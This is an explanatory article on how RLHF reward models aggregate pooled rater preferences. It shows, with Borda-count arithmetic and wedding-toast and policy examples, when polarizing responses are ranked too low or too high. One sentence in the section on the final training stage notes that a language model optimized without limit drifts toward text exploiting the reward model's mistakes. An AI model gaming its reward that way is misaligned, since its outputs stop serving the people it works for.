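# How reward models treat polarizing and consensus responses, and whether RLHF makes language models bland

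## What does it mean to train a language model on pooled preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. It suits tasks such as writing a poem, a piece of advice or an apology, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they like better. Developers use human judgments to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response to a prompt a single number. The language model then learns to produce responses that get high numbers.

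The judgments come from many people, known as raters, annotators or labelers. Developers usually pool them, putting every comparison into one dataset without using any record of who made it. Pooling evens out individual mistakes when raters share a standard, but when they want different things, it also determines whose preferences prevail, by a rule nobody deliberately chose. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, Halpern, Micha and colleagues observe that the usual methods treat raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. They also report an old objection to the Borda count, the voting rule that pooled training resembles, which is that a response everyone finds passable can beat a distinctive one that draws both strong support and strong opposition. *Open Problems in Differentiable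 Social Choice* (2026) applies this objection to trained models, suggesting that some may feel like "the safe average" because of the statistics of their training, and not only because of deliberate safety work.

### From votes to a score

Suppose a user asks for a short toast for their sister's wedding. The developers take a language model that already follows instructions and sample several toasts from it. One is a roast with jokes about the bride's past boyfriends, and another is warm and conventional. Raters see the two side by side and pick one.

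OpenAI's InstructGPT project set the pattern for this work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by just one contractor each.

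Raters often report how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes scales of five or eight points that run from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. Developers then commonly reduce each rating to a win or a loss before they train the reward model, so a rater who loathes the roast and one who mildly prefers the other toast are recorded the same way.

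Suppose ten raters judge the pair and seven prefer the roast. The developers can keep all ten votes or take the majority and record a win for the roast. Many prominent projects take the majority, according to Halpern and colleagues, and a 7–3 split then looks the same as 10–0. Either way, the reward model receives the prompt and the toasts but no information about the raters. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, and a rater's identity is one of their main examples. Developers who want to model each rater separately often lack the data to do so, because large datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons per person, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026).

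The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To connect these numbers with votes, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the two responses have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

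Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. As the gap widens, the higher-scoring response's chance rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards certainty. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, so it can also be calculated from the split in preferences. A 70:30 split corresponds to a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

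Training consists of adjusting the reward model until its scores fit the recorded votes. The measure of misfit, called the loss, is for each comparison

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response already scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. With seven votes for the roast and three against, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero, 0.61 at a gap of 0.85, and 0.95 at a gap of 3, where each of the three dissenting votes adds a large loss. The average is lowest when the gap implies a 70 percent chance of preferring the roast, matching the vote share. If the developers keep only the majority label, the dissenting votes are lost and the loss on this pair keeps falling as the gap widens. Then only the other comparisons, and limits on how long or how freely the model trains,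 keep the gap from growing indefinitely.

In practice a reward model usually gets one vote on each of many similar pairs, rather than ten votes on one pair, and the score gap is a compromise among those votes. The model is fitted to the pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines as the plain average of the individual raters' probabilities. A pooled probability of 70% can therefore come from seven firm supporters and three firm opponents, or from half the raters choosing the roast nine times out of ten and the other half choosing it five times out of ten. With more than two responses, the scores have to fit all the pairs at once, and in the ideal case they rank the responses by Borda score, the average share of comparisons that each response wins.

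### From a score to a trained model

In the last stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human judgment. A language model optimized for these scores without limit drifts towards text that exploits the reward model's mistakes.

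The effect of a divided vote depends heavily on how strongly training favors high-scoring responses. In Halpern and colleagues' idealized solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ sets that strength. Suppose the two toasts start out equally likely and the roast scores 0.85 higher. At $\beta = 1$, the model produces them in the ratio 70:30, matching the raters' vote. At $\beta = 5$, the same 70% majority leads the model to produce the roast about 69 times as often as the other toast.

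RLHF is now only one part of this phase of training. Lambert describes how developers have added stages that reward verifiably correct answers in mathematics and code, and stages that merge several specialist models into one. Bradley–Terry reward models remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still has an RLHF stage, which uses a ready-made reward model and needs no new human labels. Other developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this method has the same aggregation problem, since it too lacks a theory of whose preferences count.

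### Polarizing responses, consensus responses and contested pairs

Suppose the ten raters also score each toast from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The table shows how many raters give each score.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Conventional toast | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The roast is a polarizing response, with ratings clustered at both ends of the scale because some people strongly support it and others strongly oppose it. The conventional toast is a consensus response, acceptable to nearly everyone whether or not it is anyone's favourite. The two have the same mean rating but different spreads, and a single score per response cannot show that difference.

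A contested pair is something else. It consists of two responses over which raters split, and the split alone does not reveal how anyone feels about either of them. Take a short toast and a long one, both well written:

| Response | Raters 1–5 | Raters 6–10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short toast | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Long toast | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |

The vote is 5–5, but nobody dislikes either toast. Real datasets contain many pairs like this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and raters disagree about which is better. In other pairs from the paper, raters split over headings and lists, or over two versions of a bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Some disagreements look more heated, such as when one response explains how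 to physically discipline a pet and the other refuses.

A polarizing response can also appear in a pair that is not contested. If the roast is compared with a toast that gets the bride's name wrong, all ten raters may well choose the roast, even though it is as polarizing as before. Studies of disagreement mostly start from contested pairs because researchers can identify them from comparison data. Their results apply to polarizing responses only with further evidence about how strongly the raters felt.

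### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint that pooled preferences make language models bland combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The ranking claim is that pooling gives polarizing responses lower scores than they deserve. Whether it does depends on how votes add up, so anyone can work it out on paper after making assumptions about what the raters want and which responses they compare.

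The detection claim is that reward models don't detect disagreement among raters, and score a contested pair of responses as decisively as a pair on which everyone agrees. Testing this requires trained reward models and response pairs with several votes each. For Zhang and colleagues, a good result would be a large score gap where raters agree and a smaller gap or a tie where they disagree.

The claim that RLHF makes language models bland is about the text users read. To support it, researchers have to compare language models before and after training and separate the effect of the reward from the other effects of training.

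None of these claims implies the others. A reward model could match every vote share, with a gap of 0.85 for 70:30 and zero for 50:50, and still place polarizing responses low in the overall order. It could also be far too confident about contested pairs while scoring the polarizing response higher in most of them. And a language model can become bland for reasons that have little to do with pooling. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, offering several possible answers even when the context made one fairly clear. They suspected this was because their guidelines told labelers to reward epistemic humility. Labelers who followed those guidelines would presumably have taught the model the same habit even if they had agreed with one another completely.

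### Too low by what measure?

Whether a score is too low depends on the standard used, and three are common. Average utility is the mean value that raters place on a response, taking into account how strongly each one feels. Under majority preference, the better response is the one that more raters choose. The third standard is how much the response is worth to the worst-off rater, the one it pleases least.

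The two wedding toasts rank differently under these criteria. If the ratings stand in for utilities, both toasts have an average utility of 3.8. The roast wins the majority vote 7 to 3, but the conventional toast is better for the worst-off rater, since its lowest rating is 3 and the roast's is 1. A reward model that scores the roast 0.85 higher is therefore right if the goal is majority preference, overrates the roast if the goal is average utility, and ranks the toasts in the wrong order if the goal is to do best by the worst-off rater.

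Average utility and majority preference can favour different answers when a minority has more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well-off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose, for example, that 80 students each lose one unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20 each gain ten. Most students would prefer that the chatbot not mention it, but mentioning it would raise total utility by 120 units.

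Theorists often take average utility as the default, partly because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) invokes this theorem. If a society's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities. Critics object that pure averaging ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with a response worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but multiplying utilities instead of adding them favours the first response, since for two people 2 × 2 exceeds 3 × 1.

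In practice, optimizing for average utility or for the worst-off rater also requires knowing how strongly people feel, on a scale that allows comparison between them, and win-or-loss records do not contain this information. If each rater contributes one comparison, a population that does not care either way and a population split evenly between people who love one response and people who hate it both produce a 50:50 vote. The reward model gives the two responses equal scores in both cases, and no one can tell from the data which case produced the vote.

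### What "bland" can mean

People also use "bland" for at least three different faults. One is neutrality or hedging, as when InstructGPT listed several answers to a question that had only one.

A response can instead be vague or typical. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) describes vagueness as making many non-specific claims in place of a few specific ones. If a user asks about the benefits of exercise, a specific response explains that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague response says, without hedging, that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being, which gives the user little information. Typical responses are similar in that they take the most expected form, like the conventional toast.

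The remaining sense is homogeneity, or similarity among the responses that one or more models give to the same prompt. Someone can detect this fault only by sampling many responses and comparing them. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can cause it even where the reward would support a wider range of responses.

A bias against polarizing responses would most directly encourage neutrality, because taking a side reliably provokes opposition. It is less closely connected to vagueness, since a specific answer about visceral fat offends hardly anyone. Homogeneity can arise without such a bias. If the reward model scores the roast above every other toast, and training optimizes hard enough for that score, the model will write the roast for every bride.

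## How does a standard reward model rank a response that splits its raters?

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda scores. How strongly raters like or dislike a response therefore affects its rank only if it changes which response they pick in a comparison.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the key equation in 1929, in a paper on rating players from tournament results, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Both assumed that the results reflected a single scale of strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the mathematics to RLHF, where votes come from people who want different things.

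### Counting wins

Take one prompt and a set of $n$ possible responses. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, with an indifferent rater counting as half a vote for each. The Borda score of $a$ is its average share against the other responses:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

A response that nearly always wins has a score close to 1, and one that nearly always loses has a score close to 0.

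Siththaranjan and colleagues write a rater's utility as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context. Given $z$, the rater picks the response with the higher utility, and $p(a,b)$ is the average of those picks over all values of $z$. The theorem applies whether $z$ is the rater's identity, the day of the week, a random slip of judgment, or the question the rater was answering. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, combines comparisons of which response is more helpful with comparisons of which is less harmful. A reward model trained on both parts without labels to distinguish them faces a split vote even if every rater has identical values.

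The wedding toasts show how the Borda order can differ from a majority vote. Seven of the ten raters prefer the roast to the conventional toast. Suppose the set also contains two weaker versions of the conventional toast. The seven rank the roast first, then the three conventional toasts from best to worst. The other three rank the conventional toasts in the same order and put the roast last.

| Toast | Wins per rater among the seven | Wins per rater among the three | Borda score |
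|---|---|---|---|
| Roast | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.70 |
| Conventional toast | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.77 |
| Weaker version | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.43 |
| Weakest version | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.10 |

The reward model ranks the conventional toast first, although raters prefer the roast to it 7–3. This is because the conventional toast beats each of the two weaker toasts 10–0, while the roast beats each of them only 7–3. If the set held only the roast and the conventional toast, the model would rank the roast first.

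### From the loss to the order

To see why a reward model follows this count, suppose that developers have unlimited votes on every pair and sample all pairs equally often. Write $\sigma$ for the logistic curve and $r_a$ for the reward of response $a$. Training then minimizes

$$-\sum_{\text{pairs } a,b}\Big[p(a,b)\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)+p(b,a)\log\sigma(r_b-r_a)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r_a^2$$

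The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss from before, weighted by the vote shares. The second part is a regularization term, a small penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large rewards. It ensures that there is exactly one best set of rewards. Without it there may be none, because the loss keeps falling as the reward of a response that wins every comparison rises.

At that minimum, a tiny change in any single reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each $r_a$ is zero:

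$$\sum_{b\neq a}\Big[\sigma(r_a-r_b)-p(a,b)\Big]+\lambda r_a=0$$

Each bracket is the predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ minus the share of raters who prefer $a$. If $\lambda$ is negligible, these errors have to cancel, so the fitted model can overrate a response against some opponents as long as it underrates that response against others by the same total. In terms of win rates, the condition is that a response's actual average win rate equals its predicted average win rate plus a multiple of its reward (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*).

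In the toast example, with no regularization and the roast's reward set at zero, the best-fitting rewards for the three conventional toasts, from best to worst, are 0.27, −1.03 and −2.58. These rewards imply that the roast beats those toasts 43%, 74% and 93% of the time, but it actually beats each of them 70% of the time. All three predictions are wrong, although their average is the correct 70%.

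The ordering now takes one more step. Move the vote shares to the other side of the equation and add one half to both sides, as if each response had tied with itself. The result is

$$(n-1)B(a)+\tfrac{1}{2}=G(r_a), \qquad \text{where } G(t)=\sum_{b}\sigma(t-r_b)+\lambda t$$

The sum in $G$ now runs over all $n$ responses, so $G$ is the same function for every response $a$. It also increases with $t$, because the logistic curve does. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which is what the theorem states.

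Borda scores determine the order of the rewards but not the gaps between them, which depend on the full set of votes and on $\lambda$. The order matters for the final language model because, in Halpern and colleagues' idealized solution, training favours responses with higher Borda scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, given enough data, Direct Preference Optimization also raises and lowers the probabilities of responses in Borda order.

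Borda counts also reward tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the seven supporters of the roast pretend to like the conventional toast least. The conventional toast's score falls from 0.77 to 0.30, the better of the two weaker toasts rises to 0.67, and the roast wins with an unchanged 0.70. Raters who understood the rule could therefore help a polarizing favourite win by voting against its strongest rival.

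### What the proof takes for granted

Real training data departs from the assumptions in several ways, and some departures do more damage than others.

When some responses are sampled more often than others, the reward model still scores a response against its opponents, but each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) covers this case, provided that developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. Sampling both toasts from the same language model meets that condition, so the reward model scores a toast against what that language model tends to write. If it mostly writes conventional toasts, the roast is compared mostly with those.

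The equivalence no longer holds when the choice of one response depends on the other, for instance if developers deliberately pair closely matched responses. Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to that case, and they construct examples of it in which RLHF achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible average utility.

Near-duplicate responses are a related problem, since each copy counts as a separate opponent. Procaccia and colleagues proved that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the fitted rewards. In a small test, they had language models judge answers to a single prompt, with and without cloned answers. The clones shifted the standard reward model much more than a version that gives less weight to similar answers. The number of versions of the same safe toast can therefore affect how a polarizing roast ranks.

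Limited data makes the ranking less reliable but does not bias it in a known direction. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, the possible loss from sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, and it grows as the least-sampled response becomes rarer. Responses that seldom appear in the data are therefore the hardest to rank correctly.

The least realistic assumption is that each response's score can be adjusted independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so a change that improves the fit on one response also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the best-fitting reward can rank a response lower even though every rater prefers it. This happens because ranking that pair wrongly allows a better fit on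 comparisons that weigh more in the total loss. Later work extended the result to more flexible reward models. These are constructed cases, so they show that the guarantee can fail but not how often it does.

Finally, the theorem describes training on all the votes. If developers keep only the majority label for each pair, every $p(a,b)$ becomes 0 or 1, and the Borda score becomes the share of contests that a response wins by majority. Social choice theorists call ranking by this share the Copeland rule. In the toast example, the roast wins all three of its contests 7–3, so it comes first. Whether pooling favours the conventional toast can therefore depend on how developers clean the data before training.

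### Percentiles in place of strength of feeling

A second result from Siththaranjan and colleagues explains what the Borda score does with strong feelings. The score averages over raters and over opponents, and the order of averaging makes no difference. Averaging over opponents first gives, for a single rater, the share of responses that this rater places below $a$. That share is the response's percentile in the rater's own ranking, with ties counting half. Averaging over raters then gives

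$$B(a)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

where $F_z$ converts rater $z$'s utility into a percentile and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over raters. Average utility is the same expression without the conversion, $\mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$. The whole difference between the two standards lies in $F_z$.

Suppose each rater's utilities for the possible responses follow a bell curve. The table converts a rater's utility for a response, in standard deviations above or below that rater's average, into a percentile.

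| Utility (standard deviations) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.1 | 2.3 | 15.9 | 50 | 84.1 | 97.7 | 99.9 |

When a rater's opinion of a response rises from average to one standard deviation above average, the response moves up 34 points in that rater's percentile ranking. A rise from two standard deviations above average to three adds only two points. The bottom of the scale works the same way, so a response loses little more from being loathed than from being strongly disliked.

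The formula doesn't penalize disagreement itself, because it doesn't measure how far raters differ from one another. If half the raters place a response two standard deviations above their average and half place it two below, its percentiles are 97.7 and 2.3, and its Borda score is 0.50. A response that every rater finds exactly average also scores 0.50, so the reward model gives both the same reward. They also have the same average utility, so the tie is correct by that standard.

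A polarizing response loses ground when reducing strength of preference to rank takes more from its support than from its opposition, and it gains ground when the reverse is true. If a share $s$ of raters rank a response first and the rest rank it last, its Borda score is $s$, no matter how much its supporters like it. To beat a response that every rater places at the 75th percentile, it needs more than three quarters of raters to rank it first.

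Halpern and colleagues' remark that Borda "downranks polarizing responses" is based on that arithmetic, but it isn't true in general, because the polarizing response in the symmetrical example above is not ranked lower. The prediction about "the safe average" in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* is based on the same theorem, not on measurements of trained models.

### When the order matches average utility

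Siththaranjan and colleagues also found a condition under which the flattening does no harm to the order. Split each rater's utility for a response into the average over all raters and a personal deviation from it:

$$u(a,z)=\bar{u}(a)+\varepsilon(a)$$

The condition has two parts. First, the deviations for different responses must be independent draws from the same distribution. Second, the difference between two deviations must have some probability of falling arbitrarily close to zero on either side, so that even a small advantage in average utility changes some votes. Normal and uniform distributions both qualify. If the condition holds, the reward model ranks responses in order of average utility.

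Suppose response $a$ has a higher average utility than response $b$, and raters' opinions of each have the same spread around its average. Then $a$ beats any third response at least as often as $b$ does, and it beats $b$ in more than half of their direct comparisons. If the deviations are normal with standard deviation 1, for instance, a response with a one-unit advantage in average utility wins 76% of direct comparisons. Adding up the win rates over all opponents gives $a$ the higher Borda score.

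Ordinary noise in judgment may come close to meeting this condition. If raters broadly agree about quality and occasionally misjudge each response to about the same degree, pooling their judgments works as intended. The condition can also hold when people truly disagree. If every candidate toast were a roast that offended a separate, equally large random group of guests, the toast with the highest average utility would still rank first.

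The condition fails when the choice is between a polarizing response and a consensus response, because the two have different spreads by definition. Independence is also doubtful, because a guest who loves one roast will probably enjoy the next. The order could still be right, since the theorem describes only one set of circumstances in which it is, but nobody can assume that it is.

### A simulated case

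Siththaranjan and colleagues used an exactly solvable example to show what happens when only some options divide people. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the raters form two equal groups. Every rater values an option $a$ below 0.8 at $a$. From 0.8 upwards, one group values an option $a$ at $2a$ and the other values it at zero. The average utility is $a$ across the whole range, so the option with the highest average utility is 1.0, which half the raters value at 2 and the rest value at zero.

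The Borda score of an option below 0.8 comes from two kinds of opponent:

- It beats every lower option in the eyes of all raters. Those options make up a fraction $a$ of the range.
- The polarizing options make up 0.2 of the range. It loses to them among the raters who like them and beats them among the raters who don't, which adds half of 0.2, or 0.1.

The total is $a + 0.1$.

For an option at 0.8 or above, it is easier to take the two groups of raters in turn:

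- The raters who like it prefer it to everything lower on the scale, so their percentile for it is $a$.
- The other raters prefer every agreed option to it. They are indifferent between it and the rest of the polarizing options, which are all worth nothing to them. These ties give it half of 0.2, so their percentile for it is 0.1.

The average of the two is $(a + 0.1)/2$, or $0.5a + 0.05$. The table gives some examples.

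| Option | Worth to one half of raters | Worth to the other half | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

The reward model's score rises with average utility to almost 0.9, then drops by half where raters' opinions divide, even though average utility keeps rising. The polarizing options have average utilities from 0.8 to 1.0, but they rank level with agreed options that have average utilities of only 0.35 to 0.45. A language model that maximized this reward would choose options with an average utility just below 0.8 and avoid all the polarizing ones.

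If the supporters valued the top options at $200a$ instead of $2a$, option 1.0 would have an average utility of 100, but its Borda score would still be 0.55. Those raters already rank it above every other option, so their percentile for it cannot rise.

A direct vote doesn't reveal the gap either. Half the raters prefer the polarizing option 0.9 to any agreed option above zero, and the other half don't, so each vote is evenly split. To match all those votes, a reward model would have to give option 0.9 the same reward as every one of those agreed options. It can't, because all raters agree that some of them are better than others. The fitted model matches the average instead, and gives option 0.9 the same reward as agreed option 0.4.

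Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained an ordinary reward model on simulated comparisons from this population. Its rewards closely followed the Borda score and diverged from average utility where the theorem predicts. (A distributional reward model trained for the same case assigned a wide spread of scores to the options above 0.8, so the data did contain some evidence of the division.) The experiment confirms that a trained model can behave as the proof describes. However, the voters were artificial and a single number fully described each option, whereas reward models for text have to infer much more from much less information.

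### College aid and the risk of listening to extremes

The same authors' college-admissions chatbot example shows who can lose from the flattening. The hidden context is family income. In the earlier figures, 80 students each lose one unit from reading about the Pell Grant, and 20 each gain ten. If two responses differ only in whether they mention the grant, the one that omits it wins by 80 votes to 20, and the reward model scores it ln 4, or about 1.4, higher. The gap would be the same if each of the 20 gained a thousand units.

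Suppose instead the company could ask students how much they value each response, on a scale that means the same to everyone, and train a model to predict those values by least squares. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that such a model's estimates converge to each response's average utility. It would score mentioning the grant higher by 1.2 units per student.

The paper does not recommend that developers always restore the lost intensity. It says that flattening can help or harm depending on the setting, and that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A small change to its example shows the danger. If one of the 80 better-off students lost 150 units from reading about the grant, or convincingly claimed to, the total for all 100 students would fall from a gain of 120 to a loss of 29. That student would decide the matter for everyone, whereas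 in a pooled vote they would have only one of 100 votes.

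## When is a polarizing response ranked too low, and when too high?

A reward model trained on pooled votes can rank a polarizing response too low or too high relative to its average utility. The ranking depends on which other responses the raters saw. It can also miss how strongly they feel, which affects average utility but may not show in their votes.

### One weak response changes the order

Suppose five raters value three responses to a prompt as follows. D divides the raters, C is a consensus response, and W is a slightly weaker version of C.

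| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| W | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the raters compare only D and C, D wins 60:40 and gets the higher reward, which is the correct order by average utility. Adding W helps C in the same way that the weaker toasts helped the conventional one. Every rater prefers C to W, so C's Borda score rises from 0.4 to 0.7. D beats W only 60:40, so its score stays at 0.6. W scores 0.2. The reward model now ranks C first, although no rater has changed their mind about D or C.

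The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let a share $p$ of raters put D first and the rest put it last, and let there be $k$ weak responses that everyone ranks below C. D scores $p$ however many weak responses there are. C wins a share $1-p$ of its votes against D and all its votes against the weak responses, so it overtakes D when

$$\frac{(1-p)+k}{k+1} > p, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad k > \frac{2p-1}{1-p}$$

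| Support for D | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak responses C needs to overtake it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 19 |

A language model can easily produce 19 mediocre answers to a prompt, so even very broad support does not guarantee D first place.

Weak responses that resemble D help it. Suppose the set also includes V, a poorer version of D worth 9 to the first three raters and nothing to the other two. D's supporters prefer D to V and the others are indifferent, so D beats V 80:20, while C loses to V 40:60. With all four responses in the set, D scores 0.67, C 0.60, V 0.47 and W 0.27, which puts D back in first place. Whether C or D ranks first depends on whether the set holds more poor imitations of the consensus response or of the polarizing one.

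D can also rank too high. Suppose three consensus responses, worth 7, 8 and 9 to everyone, replace C and W. D's three supporters still like it best, so it still scores 0.6, while the others score 0.13, 0.47 and 0.80, in that order. The reward model therefore ranks D second, even though D has the lowest average utility of the four.

A reward model generally ranks a response that 60% of raters put first and 40% put last above about 60% of the consensus responses it is compared with. D's average utility is 6, so the model ranks it too low if clearly more than 60% of those responses are worth less than 6, and too high if clearly fewer than 60% are.

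### The same votes can hide opposite mistakes

If D's three supporters in the earlier example valued it at 6 instead of 10, they would still prefer it to C and W, so every comparison would have the same result. But D's average utility would fall from 6 to 3.6, the lowest of the three.

| Place | Reward model's order | Order by average utility if supporters value D at 10 | Order by average utility if they value D at 6 |
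|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D (6) | C (5) |
| 2 | D | C (5) | W (4) |
| 3 | W | W (4) | D (3.6) |

The reward model ranks D second in both cases, which is one place too low in the first and one place too high in the second.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this problem if it sees only such comparisons. Their proof uses two responses, the first of which everyone values at 0. In one population, half the raters value the second at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the raters prefer each response, so a method that always draws the same conclusion from the same data must get one of the populations wrong.

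The theorem holds even with unlimited votes on every pair, and it applies to any deterministic method, not only the Bradley–Terry model. Recording who cast each vote would not help in the five-rater example, because each rater ranks the three responses the same way in both versions. Someone who sees a reward model rank a polarizing response below a consensus response therefore cannot tell from these votes alone whether the ranking is wrong. They also need evidence of how much the raters care.

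A reward model can rank a polarizing response too low even when the majority in every pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. When D is worth 10 to its supporters, most raters prefer D to C, D to W and C to W, and average utility gives the same order, but the reward model ranks C first. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a very similar example, in which 60% of raters value one response at 10 and the rest value it at 0. That response has more than twice the average utility of its nearest rival and wins both its contests by 60:40, but it still comes second.

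### Does pooling favour the centre?

People who complain about blandness often say that pooling raters' preferences pulls every answer towards the middle. Suppose a user asks whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and five possible answers range from strongly for the charge to strongly against it. Raters prefer answers closer to their own view and count two equally distant answers as a tie. The table gives the answers' Borda scores for four populations of raters.

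| Raters | Strongly for | Mildly for | Balanced | Mildly against | Strongly against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half strongly for, half strongly against | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One third each strongly for, balanced, strongly against | 0.375 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.375 |
| 60% strongly for, 40% strongly against | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 55% strongly for, 45% balanced | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

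When raters are split equally between two opposite extremes, the balanced answer scores no higher than the extreme ones, because the two camps disagree about which answer is better in every pair. The balanced answer scores highest once a third of the raters hold a balanced view. If one extreme camp is larger and no raters hold a balanced view, that camp's answer scores highest and the scores fall steadily towards the other extreme.

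The results so far resemble the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black published in 1948. If the options lie on a line and voters prefer options closer to their own favourite, the median voter's favourite never loses a majority vote to another option. With three equal camps, the median voter holds the balanced view, and the balanced answer beats each of the others 2 to 1. With two equal camps, every point between them is a median, which fits the five-way tie.

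The theorem concerns majority votes between two options, but a Borda score averages over many pairs. In the last row of the table, the median voter is strongly for the charge, and the "strongly for" answer beats every other by a majority, yet it has only the third-highest Borda score. The balanced answer beats both "against" answers unanimously, while the "strongly for" answer beats "mildly against" only 55:45. The two "against" answers have the same effect as W. Without them, the remaining scores would be 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, and the median voter's favourite would come first.

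Even the five-way tie can be a mistake, depending on how quickly people lose interest as an answer moves away from their own view:

- If each step away costs a rater the same amount, all five answers have the same average utility and the tie is correct.
- If small departures hardly matter but large ones are infuriating, the balanced answer has the highest average utility. When the loss grows with the square of the distance, for instance, and a rater's own answer is worth 16, the balanced answer averages 12 and the two extreme ones average 8. The reward model then undervalues the centre.
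- If raters care only about getting exactly their own view, each extreme answer is worth something to half of them and the balanced answer is worth nothing to anyone. The reward model then undervalues the extremes.

### What hesitation reveals

The raters in these examples always choose the response they value more. Real raters sometimes make mistakes, probably more often when they care less. Gölz and colleagues account for this by giving each rater their own Bradley–Terry model, with the score gap replaced by $\eta\,(u_A-u_B)$. Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are that rater's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ measures how reliably choices follow them. If a rater picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6.

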